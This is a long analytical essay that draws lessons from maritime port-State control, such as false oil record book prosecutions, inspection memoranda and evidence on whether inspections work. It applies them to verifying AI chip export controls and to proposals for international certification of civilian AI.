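The *Norstar* case (2019) arose after Italian prosecutors ordered the seizure of a Panamanian-flagged tanker that supplied fuel to yachts on the high seas. A majority of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that States may neither enforce their laws against foreign ships on the high seas nor extend those laws to the ships' lawful activities there. Seven judges disagreed on the second point. Ringbom sides with them, arguing that a State may act later, in port, if it has a recognised basis for doing so.

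The ruling probably does not affect Article 218, which is an express exception and covers only unlawful discharges. The ruling is a greater obstacle to a port State that wants to apply its own rules to conduct that the flag State allows.

### False record books in American ports

The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, but Ringbom notes that it has consistently treated the convention's provisions on ship pollution as customary law, which binds States without a treaty. US prosecutors seldom need to rely on those provisions. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which puts MARPOL into American law, applies to foreign ships while they are in US waters. A knowing violation is a felony, and the rules under the Act require ships to maintain an oil record book.

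A case often starts when a crew member gives the Coast Guard photographs or a video of a bypass pipe. Officers then board the ship and check the record book against the tanks and pipes. The government can withhold the ship's permission to leave until the owner posts a bond. The owner usually agrees to pay and house the crew members who stay behind as witnesses. Prosecutors then charge the company, and sometimes the chief engineer, with bringing a false record book into port.

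Defendants have argued that any offence took place at sea, when the engineer left out the entry, and that only the flag State could punish it. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the duty to maintain a record book includes having an accurate one on entering an American port. Another appeals court followed that ruling the next year in a case against Ionia Management, a Greek company.

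An earlier decision, *United States v. Abrogar* (2006), shows the limits of this approach. The appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to increase a chief engineer's sentence for the ship's discharges on the high seas. Those discharges were not crimes under American law, so his only offence was the false record book.

Because the offence takes place in port, the treaty limits on Article 218 cases do not apply. No other State has to request the prosecution, the flag State cannot suspend it under Article 228, and the court can send an engineer to prison. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a way to "territorialize" a violation committed abroad, and they find it somewhat surprising that few States have protested. Kopela describes similar fishing laws that make it an offence to give the port a false declaration. She also cites the legal scholar Brian Smith's objection that port conditions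 regulating conduct abroad are "tactical avoidances" of the limits on jurisdiction.

The objection is weaker for record books than for other port conditions, because MARPOL already requires ships to keep the books and to make accurate entries. The United States is checking compliance with a duty that the flag State has also accepted.

The law lets a judge give up to half of the fine under the Act to people whose information led to the conviction. For many seafarers that can be worth more than a decade's wages. The sums have varied widely:

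- Overseas Shipholding Group, an American tanker company, agreed to pay $37 million in a set of cases that ended in 2007. Judges awarded 12 crew members $437,500 each, or $5.25 million in all.
- Princess Cruise Lines received a $40 million penalty in 2017, the largest for deliberate pollution from ships up to then. The judge awarded $1 million to the engineer who had reported it.
- Pacific Carriers, a Singapore company, received a $12 million penalty in 2020 for offences that included concealing oily discharges from the bulk carrier *Pac Antares*.
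- Two related companies that operated the tanker *PS Dream* received fines totalling $2 million in 2024 over its false record book.

The maximum fine for a company is usually $500,000 per offence, or twice the gain or loss the offence caused. Prosecutors can treat each port call with a false record book as a separate offence, so an operator whose ship makes six such calls at American ports could be fined $3 million.

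The Princess case also shows how the two routes differ. In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* found colleagues using a "magic pipe" to dump oily waste. He left the ship in Southampton and told the British authorities, who passed his evidence to the US Coast Guard. The Coast Guard examined the ship when it reached New York. One of the discharges was 23 miles off the English coast, so an Article 218 case over it would probably have needed a request from Britain. The ship was registered in Bermuda, a British territory, so Britain could also have taken over the case as the flag State.

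Shipowners complain that the rewards encourage sailors to save evidence for an American port instead of telling the company. This is a drawback, since a company told earlier could stop the dumping sooner. But without insiders, officers would miss many of the cases in which the crew kept a plausible oil record book and removed the bypass pipe before arrival.

### Why Article 218 does not fit AI training

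An equivalent of Article 218 for AI would let a country punish a company for a forbidden training run abroad if the company or its equipment later came under that country's jurisdiction. No published proposal appears to develop this comparison.

The main obstacle is that Article 218 lets port States enforce only rules that States have already agreed. Port officers can compare a discharge with MARPOL's limit of 15 parts per million, but no treaty sets a comparable limit on training an AI model. A country that punished foreign training runs under its own law would go beyond what Article 218 allows for ships, and the other State could object as Panama did in the *Norstar* case.

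Article 218 lets port States act without a request against discharges on the high seas because those waters are outside every country's territory. Almost every data centre is on some country's land, so a treaty modelled on Article 218 would treat a training run like a discharge in another State's waters. The importing country would usually need a request from the country that hosted the data centre, and a host government that had approved the training would not make one. The treaty could address this by allowing a request from any member that the model threatened, as paragraph 2 of Article 218 already does for pollution.

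The Lacey Act, an American wildlife law, offers another possibility because it concerns goods. Under the Act, Kopela explains, it is an offence to import or buy fish taken in violation of a foreign law. A country could similarly forbid the import of AI servers exported in breach of another country's controls. Such a law would need no treaty on training, but it would require the importing country to enforce foreign export rules that it might not support.

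### A false log on a returning server

The false-record method works without agreement on what people may do with AI chips, because a country need only require a true record for goods entering its territory. Prosecutors in chip-smuggling cases already charge people with making false export declarations, but those declarations cover where goods are going, not how they were used.

Suppose a country requires every used AI server entering it to come with a usage log. The log lists where the server operated, who ran it and for how many hours, and which other servers it worked with. A cloud company abroad sends back an eight-chip server for repair after 30 months, or about 21,900 hours. The log shows 6,000 hours of operation at one address.

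At the repair centre, an officer finds that the server's storage drives have recorded 20,000 hours with the power on, which leaves 14,000 hours unexplained. The server may have been idle, or a technician may have moved the drives from another machine. The officer asks for the data centre's electricity bills. At a full load of 10 kilowatts, the server would have used 140,000 kilowatt-hours over the missing hours, far more than if it had been idle. If the bills match a full load, the log is probably false.

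The offence would be presenting a false log, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the company trained a forbidden model or rented the server to a forbidden customer.

For the log to be good evidence in court, several conditions would have to hold:

- **A duty on a named person.** The law would have to say who keeps the log and who presents it. A ship's officers sign the oil record book, so prosecutors know whom to question.
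- **A link to the machine.** The log would have to carry the serial numbers of the chips, and each chip would have to sign its entries with a secret key that the owner cannot copy. Otherwise the owner could attach a clean log from another server.
- **No way to erase or pause it.** The entries would need to survive a restart, and any gap would have to be visible.
- **A reliable clock.** An owner who could change the date could move hours of work from a forbidden site to a permitted one.
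- **A second source.** Officers would need something independent to compare with the log, such as drive records, electricity bills or the maker's service history.
- **Proof of knowledge.** A dealer who buys a server from a bankrupt company may pass on a false log in good faith. Each owner would have to sign for its own period, so that prosecutors could identify who had lied.

A court would also need a witness, probably an engineer from the chipmaker, to explain how the log works and how often it is wrong. MARPOL avoids part of this problem for ships by making a certified copy of a record book entry admissible.

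Current chips meet only some of these conditions. Nvidia's H100 holds a secret key that it can use to sign a report on its identity and firmware (its built-in control software). That key could in principle sign a usage log too. But the energy counter that Nvidia's management software reads resets to zero when someone reloads the driver, the program that connects the chip to the operating system. Server makers and cloud companies keep other records, but the owner can usually delete them. A logging rule would therefore require new firmware, and possibly new hardware, before it could support many prosecutions.

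The log would also show more about how long the chips ran than about what they were used for. If a company trained a model for 90 days on 1,024 chips, the log of one eight-chip server might show that it ran continuously alongside 127 others, but not what they were training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory, and that developers keep a record of each large training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether the fingerprints matched a declared run. The scheme needs the developer's cooperation, but a fingerprint that matched no declared run would be strong evidence of a false record.

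Rewards might work at least as well in data centres as on ships, since technicians can see which servers are running and who is using them. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to pay people who report export-control violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Reporting might be more dangerous for a technician abroad than for a sailor, who can speak to the Coast Guard in an American port. The technician may have to report from inside a country that tolerates chip diversion.

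The larger weakness is that the server may never come back, because its owner can have it repaired locally or run it until it fails. Chipmakers could make diverted machines less reliable and less valuable by refusing repairs, spare parts and software updates to any server without a valid log, but they could not stop an owner from using a machine that still worked.

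## Regional cooperation and countries outside the rules

A port that inspects strictly can lose traffic to a laxer neighbour, and so can an airport that checks chips. Port States address this by following common inspection rules and sharing the results.

### How the memoranda work

Nine regional regimes and the US Coast Guard's separate system cover most of the world's ports. A regional memorandum is an agreement among maritime authorities, not a treaty, and the Paris MoU (2022) describes its memorandum as a "voluntary agreement". Officers' powers come from national law and from conventions such as MARPOL. A memorandum adds no new powers, but its members promise to use the ones they have in the same way.

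EU law backs part of that promise. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), the Paris members decide by consensus at a yearly committee meeting, and an EU directive makes some of their decisions binding on EU countries.

A typical regime has a committee, a secretariat and a database. The Paris regime has its secretariat in The Hague and its database in Lisbon, while the Asia-Pacific regime has its secretariat in Tokyo and its database in Moscow. Canada belongs to both regimes, and the US Coast Guard attends both as an observer.

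Members also run joint campaigns, in which officers add the same extra questions to their inspections for three months. In autumn 2025 the Paris and Tokyo regimes looked at how ships treat ballast water, the seawater they carry for stability, which can spread invasive species. The Tokyo MOU reports that officers in its region asked the questions on 6,930 ships, three-quarters of those they inspected in that period. They detained 184 of these ships, but only 30 for faults in ballast water management. The campaign gave authorities from Chile to Vietnam comparable figures on the same problem.

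Training serves the same purpose. The Tokyo regime and IMO ran a course from October 2025 to March 2026 for 18 officers, including one from each of seven other regimes.

IMO is now trying to connect the regional databases. It has signed updated data-exchange agreements with eight of the nine regimes and is still negotiating with the Latin American regime and the US Coast Guard. IMO plans a worldwide database that would let regimes share inspection results almost as they happen.

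### Why one strict port is not enough

The founding members of the Paris regime wrote the "need to avoid distorting competition between ports" into its preamble. An example shows the problem. Suppose a ship has a fault that would cost its owner $125,000 if officers detained it. Officers at a strict port find such faults 60% of the time, and officers at a lax port nearby find them 10% of the time. Using the lax port costs an extra $30,000 in road transport. The owner's expected costs are:

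- strict port: 0.6 × $125,000 = $75,000
- lax port: 0.1 × $125,000 + $30,000 = $42,500

The owner chooses the lax port, so the strict port loses the business and the ship sails with the fault unrepaired. If the strict port has reported the ship before, and officers at the lax port can see the report and inspect as thoroughly as the strict port would, the owner's expected cost at the lax port rises to $105,000 and the detour no longer saves money.

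Sharing inspection results also gives owners of well-run ships a reason to support the system, because it reduces repeat inspections. An earlier version of the *Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* asked members not to inspect a ship that another member had inspected within six months, unless they had clear grounds. Inspection intervals based on ships' risk scores now serve the same purpose.

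Common rules do not guarantee equally strict inspections. The Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2025)*, which covers West and Central Africa, shows that officers in Ghana found defects in 129 of 288 inspections (45%), while those in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire recorded none in 468. In the Paris MoU region, officers found defects in 60% of inspections in 2025. Incomplete reporting may explain part of the gap between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, but ships calling at neighbouring countries are unlikely to differ so much. A database full of clean reports from careless inspections could even do harm if officers elsewhere relied on them.

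### No more favourable treatment

Treaties generally do not bind countries that have not joined them, so shipowners could otherwise escape MARPOL by registering their ships in a non-member country. Article 5(4) closes this gap by requiring members to apply the convention to ships of non-members as far as necessary to ensure that they get "no more favourable treatment".

The rule is based on the port State's power over its own harbours, so the non-member does not have to consent. Under the earlier Paris text, a ship from a non-member automatically gets a more detailed inspection because it has no certificate that counts as evidence of its condition. Officers may take any substitute papers into account, but the ship must reach a comparable level of safety and environmental protection. If it does not, they can restrict or detain it.

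Countries outside the rules are at a disadvantage because inspectors normally accept a member ship's papers but not an outsider's. This difference in treatment matters most for newer standards that fewer countries have joined, such as MARPOL's annex on air pollution. It has no effect on ships that never enter a member's port, and much of the shadow fleet avoids inspection this way.

Officers in participating countries could treat any crate of AI chips without a recognised certificate as unverified and examine it, wherever it came from. No government applies such a rule to AI chips now. Under it, exporters would gain no advantage from being in a country that issues no certificates. But a server, unlike a ship, only has to arrive once, and a smuggler could choose a route that avoids every participating country.

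The concentration of chip production makes up for some of this. Most of the leading AI chips come from a few factories in Taiwan, while shipyards in many countries can build a tanker. Countries at the start of the chip supply chain could therefore refuse to send chips to a country outside the rules, which port States cannot do with ships.

### The suspension of Russia

Russia took part in the Paris regime from 1996. On 14 March 2022, after the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's infrastructure minister asked the other members to exclude Russia and stop recognising its certificates. Russia had already lost access to the inspection database, which it needed to do its share of the work. But the European Commission found that the memorandum had no procedure for removing or suspending a member.

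The Commission proposed suspending Russia, relying on a rule in the law of treaties about fundamental changes of circumstances. It preferred suspension to exclusion because the members could reverse it more easily. The committee suspended Russia in May 2022, with immediate effect and until further notice.

The members did not reject Russian certificates. The Commission reasoned that Russia issued them under international conventions, that it was still a member of IMO, and that the Paris regime had no authority to cancel them. Officers also kept inspecting Russian ships. The Paris MoU counts 83 inspections and five detentions of Russian-flagged ships from 2023 to 2025, which puts Russia on the Grey List.

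Russia is still a full member of the Asia-Pacific regime, alongside Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, and its transport ministry oversees the regime's database in Moscow. The link between that database and the Paris one is "temporarily suspended", and a working group is studying a backup. Routine technical cooperation has continued despite a serious political break in one region but not in the other. An agreement on chips would need to include rules for suspending a member from the start, and every member should hold a copy of the shared data.

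### Who holds the gateways for chips

Chips pass through fewer places than ships do, so an agreement among about ten governments could cover most of the trade. No published proposal appears to set out such a memorandum. The table lists likely participants and some reasons each might join or hold back.

| Place | Role | Reason to join | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most leading AI chips; its companies assemble many of the servers | Relies on American security support | China opposes its membership of international bodies |
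| South Korea | Makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need | Is an American ally | Its memory makers own factories in China |
| United States | Designs most of the chips and licenses their export | Needs officers abroad to enforce its rules | May not want to share intelligence or licence data |
| Malaysia | Packages and tests chips; hosts large data centres | Wants reliable access to American chips | Trades heavily with China |
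| Singapore | Invoices and distributes chips for the region | Wants to protect its name as a trading hub | Does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls as such |
| Hong Kong | Is a free port beside mainland China | Has little reason | Is part of China |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Buy chips for very large data centres; Dubai also re-exports goods | Need American licences | Have close business ties with China |
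| Netherlands | Makes the most advanced chipmaking machines; handles much of Europe's cargo | Already licenses exports of those machines | Its main producer, ASML, earns a large share of its income in China |

Mexico might also belong on the list, because Taiwanese companies assemble many AI servers there for American data centres.

Goods may never pass through the country that handles their paperwork. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Customs officers in Singapore could not inspect most of those chips, although the country's company registers and banks might hold useful evidence about the buyers.

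The existing port regimes do not group countries in a way that suits chip controls. South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong belong to the Tokyo regime, but so does mainland China, whose buyers are the main target of American controls. The Netherlands belongs to the Paris regime and the Gulf States to the Riyadh one. Taiwan is not on the Tokyo regime's list of members or observers.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, leaves out several places involved in the AI chip trade. The United States, South Korea and the Netherlands are members, but Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf States are not. Decisions need consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block them.

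### What the members would share

A chip memorandum could borrow the working parts of a port regime. As an illustration, its members might share:

- the serial numbers of servers that officers have seized or that buyers have reported missing;
- the names of importers and freight companies that made false declarations;
- a record of each inspection, including those that found nothing;
- refused licences, so that a buyer cannot take the same order to another member;
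- training and a common checklist for identifying servers and reading their labels.

Some export-control groups already work this way with refused licences. Under a "no undercut" policy, members agree not to supply a buyer whom another member has turned away.

Members would most easily agree to share seizure reports, because stealing or falsely declaring a server is an offence almost everywhere. Agreeing to share licence data would be much harder, because a list of refusals shows which companies a government suspects, and a list of approvals shows what a chipmaker sold to whom. Members could instead run a service that checks licences without naming the buyer. An officer in Dubai would enter a serial number and learn only whether it matched a valid licence for that destination.

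The interests of countries in a chip inspection arrangement would differ more than those of port States. A country that inspects tankers protects its own beaches. If Malaysia stops a server on its way to China, most of the security benefit goes to the United States, while Malaysian warehouses and airlines bear the delay. Malaysia introduced a permit rule for some of these shipments in 2025, so the burden is not prohibitive, but a lasting arrangement would probably have to compensate transit countries.

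The United States could encourage countries to join by issuing licences faster. Data centres in countries that inspect well and report honestly might get chips with fewer conditions, much as ships under flags with good records are inspected less often. The United States could also fund laboratories and training. However, a government that joined for these rewards might inspect just enough to keep them.

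The hardest choice is whether to include China. A memorandum without China would have suppliers and middlemen enforcing controls against a country that had no say in them, but members could hardly share warnings about Chinese buyers if China belonged. China takes an active part in the Tokyo regime, where a Shanghai official chaired the technical working group in 2025, because it has accepted the standards that the regime enforces, but it has accepted no comparable standard for chips.

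### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a standard, under which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies. It would cover civilian AI, defined as all AI except systems built under direct State authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes.

The scheme has four steps:

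1. Governments agree minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The IAIO audits each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, then certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

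The proposal describes three kinds of licence as one possible standard. Developers would need one to train or release a model that used more than, for example, 10²⁴ calculations. AI companies above a certain size would need a second kind, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a third. Data-centre operators would have to account for every such chip they bought and report customers who were training the most advanced models. Regulators would adjust the calculation threshold over time, partly to allow for more efficient algorithms. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ calculations.

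Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes a basic and a strong version of certification. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must put the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually leave it to others to punish a rule-breaker, since punishment is costly. Under the strong version, trade with the rule-breaker stops automatically, and a government that wants to spare it has to change its own law. Harack adds that neither version needs a treaty.

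The proposal draws on IMO and on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and the fight against money laundering. IMO audits its member States but cannot punish them, and Trager and colleagues point out that port States act on the information by delaying or refusing ships. IMO adopted a new framework for the audits in December 2025 (IMO, 2025). In the Paris region, a flag must have undergone an audit before its ships can count as low risk for port inspections.

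However, the sanction is much blunter than in shipping. A ship under a Black flag may still enter port, and it loses access only if it is itself detained repeatedly. Under the IAIO, a careful company in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers because its government had failed the audit. Aviation is a better precedent, because the United States can bar all of a country's airlines if that country's regulator does not meet international standards.

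The evidence that such systems work is mixed. Trager and colleagues note that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose several thousandfold, but better engines, radar and navigation must account for much of the improvement. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the anti-money-laundering standards in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

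### Objections to certification

The import ban is hard to enforce. A port officer can see that a ship lacks an oil alarm, but a car designed using a forbidden model looks like any other car. People can also use a foreign model over the internet without anything passing through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export-control rules to evolve. Until they do, an import ban would depend mostly on importers' declarations, which officers could check only after the fact. The export ban on chips is much more practical because chips are physical and come from few suppliers.

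Trager and colleagues raise several other objections themselves:

- **Secrets.** International inspectors could learn how leading companies build their models and pass the knowledge on. The proposal keeps inspection of companies with national regulators, so the IAIO would see mainly laws and procedures. Trager and colleagues concede that setting good standards may still require secret knowledge that governments refuse to share.
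- **Rivalry.** The great powers agree on nuclear proliferation far more than they do on AI. The proposal suggests reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, or starting with a small group. A small group is quicker to set up but has less legitimacy with everyone else.
- **Cost.** Smaller countries may be unable to afford an expert regulator. The IAIO could monitor companies for them on request, and the national government would impose any penalties.
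- **Withdrawal.** If one large market left the strong version, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink back to the basic version or collapse.
- **Trade law.** Restrictions might have to pass a test of necessity at the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues think they probably would if they followed agreed international standards and worked.

The reward for joining is also uncertain. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. Washington could still refuse chips to a country that passed every audit, which would leave U.S. rivals with little reason to apply.

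Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that even a partial consensus among a few major players would be enough to begin. They proposed in 2023 that governments agree on a structure within six months of a global summit. The summit took place in Britain in November 2023, but governments have not created the proposed body.

### Customs data and chip registers

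Any agreement on AI needs a way to find chips that a member has not declared. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined ten ways of verifying an agreement and included customs data among those that need little or no access to the suspected country. For example, investigators can compare the exports one country reports with the imports another reports.

Suppose Taiwan reports sending 40,000 AI servers to Malaysia in a year, and Malaysia reports importing 31,000. At eight chips each, the 9,000 missing servers would hold 72,000 chips. Some may have been in the air at the end of the year, or in a free trade zone that Malaysia leaves out of its import figures. The two countries may also have used different tariff codes. Investigators could start from the gap, but it would not prove smuggling. If a smuggler declares AI servers as ordinary servers in both countries, the shipment creates no gap.

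A register of individual chips would be more exact. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring one that records the owner and unique identifier of every specialised chip, and suggest that the IAIO could track chips much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps to track nuclear material. Uranium accounts always contain some measurement error because the material passes through pipes and tanks, but chips come in whole units with serial numbers, so a register could be used to identify each missing one.

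The register would have to be nearly complete. Suppose it covered 10 million chips as powerful as the H100 and lost track of 0.5% of them, or 50,000. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If one buyer had collected all the missing chips and ran them for 90 days at 35% of full speed, they would perform:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

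That is more than 100 times the threshold in the 2023 proposal. The 50,000 chips would matter far less if they were scattered among thousands of small owners, so the agency running the register should look for losses concentrated in one place, route or chain of dealers.

More recent proposals depend on knowing where chips are. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The first three only work on chips that inspectors have already located. That year, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, also proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would place any cluster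 more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring and track new chips from the factory.

Border officers could give both schemes an independent record that a particular chip entered a particular country on a particular date, which neither chipmakers nor data centres can provide. To do so, they would have to record serial numbers, because a normal customs declaration gives only a tariff code, quantity, weight and value. Chipmakers could send the serial numbers electronically with each shipment, and officers could check a random sample against the contents of the crates. The register would still lack chips already installed around the world, unless their owners declared them or inspectors found them.

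## How well port inspection works

Port inspections produce a large public record, but most of it is counts of the defects that officers found. The system exists to prevent accidents and pollution, which are harder to count. Researchers have linked inspections to fewer of the worst accidents, and most ships with defects have fewer at their next inspection. There is much less evidence that inspections make the sea cleaner.

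### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the accident rates of inspected and uninspected ships does not show how well inspection works. Officers pick ships that look dangerous, so the inspected ships are worse than the rest before anyone boards them.

Take an imaginary fleet of 10,000 ships. Of these, 2,000 are high-risk, with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and the other 8,000 have a 0.5% chance. Officers inspect 1,600 ships from each group, and each inspection cuts a ship's chance of an accident by a quarter. The expected results are:

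- inspected: 1,600 × 1.5% + 1,600 × 0.375% = 30 accidents among 3,200 ships, or 0.94%
- uninspected: 400 × 2% + 6,400 × 0.5% = 40 accidents among 6,800 ships, or 0.59%

Inspected ships have accidents about 60% more often, even though the inspections prevented ten accidents.

Researchers try to correct for differences between inspected and uninspected ships by comparing ships of the same age, type and flag. The correction is incomplete because officers also act on information missing from the databases, such as a pilot's warning or rust on the hull. The Paris risk score could provide a cleaner test. A ship with five points is due for inspection about twice as often as one with four, and the only difference between them may be that one has just turned 12 years old. Researchers could compare accidents among ships just above and just below the five-point threshold.

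### Accidents

The largest of the studies described here is by Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*. They combined 183,819 inspections from several regimes with accident records from three sources, covering six years. They used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. A model of this kind has the form:

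ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × inspection + b₂ × age + b₃ × ship type + …

Here p is the chance of an accident. If b₁ is negative, inspected ships have fewer accidents than similar uninspected ships. A value of −0.1, for instance, would mean an inspection lowers the odds of an accident by about 10%.

Knapp and Franses found that inspections had a measurable effect on very serious casualties, which IMO defines as those involving the loss of the ship, a death or severe pollution. They found no measurable effect on less serious accidents. That is a little surprising, because minor accidents are more common, which should make an effect easier to detect. One possible reason is that owners and authorities report sinkings much more reliably than minor engine fires. Like every regression on inspection data, the study can also adjust only for risks that someone recorded.

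Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, give three reasons why studies of whether inspections prevent accidents are rare. Accident data are poor, an accident's cause is hard to connect with an earlier inspection report, and nobody can observe the accidents that an inspection prevented. They also point out that inspection regimes try to predict which ships officers will detain, but could instead try to predict which ships will have accidents.

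TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports more recent research finding that more than 70% of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port inspection in the same year. Officers could have missed the dangerous ships, or they could have inspected many of them and so prevented their accidents. The figure also depends on how many ships went uninspected overall. In the Asia-Pacific region, officers inspected 69% of visiting ships in 2019, but 50% in 2020 and 57% in 2021, during the pandemic. A ship that had an incident in January would also have had little time to be inspected that year.

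A follow-up study used five years of fleet, inspection and accident data to build a model based on the kinds of ships that have serious incidents, with less weight on past detentions. The researchers say better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that officers miss. A customs service could likewise base its risk scores for AI chips on confirmed diversions, because scores based on past paperwork errors would mostly flag careless exporters.

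### Defects at the next inspection

Two other studies followed the same ships from one inspection to the next. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff analyzed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001, using Poisson models, which suit counts such as defects per ship. In 874 repeat inspections, officers reported 63% fewer defects than the time before.

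Some of that fall may be due to chance. Suppose every ship averages three defects, but each inspection records either one or five, depending on the day and the officer. If officers return soonest to ships with five, their next inspections of those ships will find three on average, a fall of 40% even if nothing has been repaired. The Swedish study has no group of uninspected ships to show how large this effect was. A count of defects also gives a missing sign the same weight as a cracked hull.

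Mejia and colleagues studied a larger sample, 42,071 inspections by 18 Indian Ocean countries from 2002 to 2009, more than half of them in Australia. Among ships with defects at one inspection, more than 60% had fewer at the next and about 30% had more. Improvement was most common among gas carriers and ships that load vehicles by ramp, at over 70%, and least common among general cargo ships, at about 55%.

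Ships also tended to have the same type of defect again. A ship with a fire or safety defect at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, compared with an average chance of 36%. The results were similar for hull structure, cargo operations and the crew's living conditions, but the effect was only about 6 points for certificates. An owner can renew a certificate cheaply, but replacing corroded steel on an old ship is expensive. Ships over 25 years old were 40 points more likely to have a structural defect than ships under five.

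An officer who has read a ship's last report will probably look in the same places first, so persistent defects do not prove that inspections fail. Still, some ships remain in bad condition after being detained. In 2025, the Tokyo MOU identified 52 ships that officers had detained at least three times within twelve months.

### Pollution

Most port inspection is about safety. MARPOL defects made up 3,960 of the 51,797 defects that officers recorded in the Paris region in 2025, or 7.6%, and 5,496 of 90,168 in the Asia-Pacific, or 6.1%. Fire safety alone made up 17% in the Paris region and 20% in the Asia-Pacific. Oil is the largest MARPOL category in both regions. Officers in the Asia-Pacific found 92 defects in oil filtering equipment serious enough to justify detention, making it one of the ten most common grounds for detention there.

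These numbers cover equipment and records, not how much oil ships put into the sea. A crew can bypass even a perfect separator, and port States rarely prosecute discharges on the high seas.

Large oil spills from tankers fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Port inspection may have contributed, but MARPOL, double hulls and satellite navigation all arrived during the same decades. The fall is also in accidents, so it is weak evidence about routine dumping of bilge water, which spill statistics seldom include. Isolating the effect of inspections on dumping would require satellite counts of slicks, linked to individual ships and their inspection dates.

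### What a rising detention rate means

The table compares 2025 with 2019, the last year before the pandemic, using figures from the Paris MoU and the Tokyo MOU.

| | Paris 2019 | Paris 2025 | Tokyo 2019 | Tokyo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 17,918 | 16,474 | 31,372 | 35,546 |
| Detentions | 536 | 688 | 983 | 1,255 |
| Detention rate | 2.99% | 4.18% | 3.13% | 3.53% |
| Defects per inspection | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

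Officers found at least one defect in 9,879 of the Paris inspections in 2025 (60%) and in 23,230 of the Tokyo ones (65%). The Paris members banned ships from their ports 19 times that year, up from 11 in 2023 but below the 21 to 34 bans a year from 2016 to 2019. Of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 were for failing to go to the agreed repair yard, and one was for sailing in breach of a detention order.

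The Paris MoU treats its high detention rate as a possible sign of falling standards. However, a rate can rise because ships are worse or because officers are better at choosing them. Suppose 10,000 ships visit a region, officers inspect 5,000, and 400 of the 10,000 have defects serious enough for detention. Random selection would find about 200 of them, a detention rate of 4%. There are two ways to reach 6%:

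- Officers choose better and find 300 of the 400, so 100 bad ships escape.
- The number of bad ships grows to 600 and officers still choose at random, so they find 300 and another 300 escape.

The published rate is the same in both cases, but three times as many bad ships escape in the second.

In the Paris figures, the detention rate for bulk carriers rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 5.4% in 2025, while the rates for general cargo and container ships fell slightly. If the bulk carrier rate had stayed at its 2023 level, officers would have detained about 132 bulk carriers in 2025 instead of 197, and the overall rate would have been 3.8%, just below its 2023 level. The recent rise in the overall rate therefore comes from bulk carriers. Either their condition has worsened or officers have become better at finding the bad ones.

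The choice of starting year also matters. The Paris detention rate was about 3.9% in both 2016 and 2017, so 2019 was a low point. *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*, from The Maritime Executive (2026), reports a claim by Survitec, a supplier of marine safety equipment, that detentions have risen by about 70% in five years. That comparison starts during the pandemic, which was keeping inspectors off ships. In the Paris and Tokyo regions together, detentions rose by 28% between 2019 and 2025, while inspections rose by about 6%.

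Defect counts also depend on what officers look for. In 2025, the year of a campaign on ballast water, the number of ballast defects recorded in the Paris region rose from 965 to 1,591, which accounts for a third of the increase in all defects since 2024. The rise was probably too fast to be explained by ships' ballast systems getting worse.

Chip seizures will be just as hard to interpret. A customs service that seizes twice as many servers this year may face twice as much smuggling or may have hired better analysts, and it could find out which only by making a fixed share of its checks random.

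### Officers who disagree

A ship that passes inspection in one port can be detained in the next. In the Asia-Pacific, Chinese officers detained 689 ships in 9,894 inspections in 2025 (6.96%), while Vietnamese officers detained three in 3,076 (0.10%). High-risk ships made up a similar share of inspections, 49% in China and 44% in Viet Nam. The ships may differ in ways the risk score doesn't reflect, but probably not enough to explain a roughly 70-fold gap.

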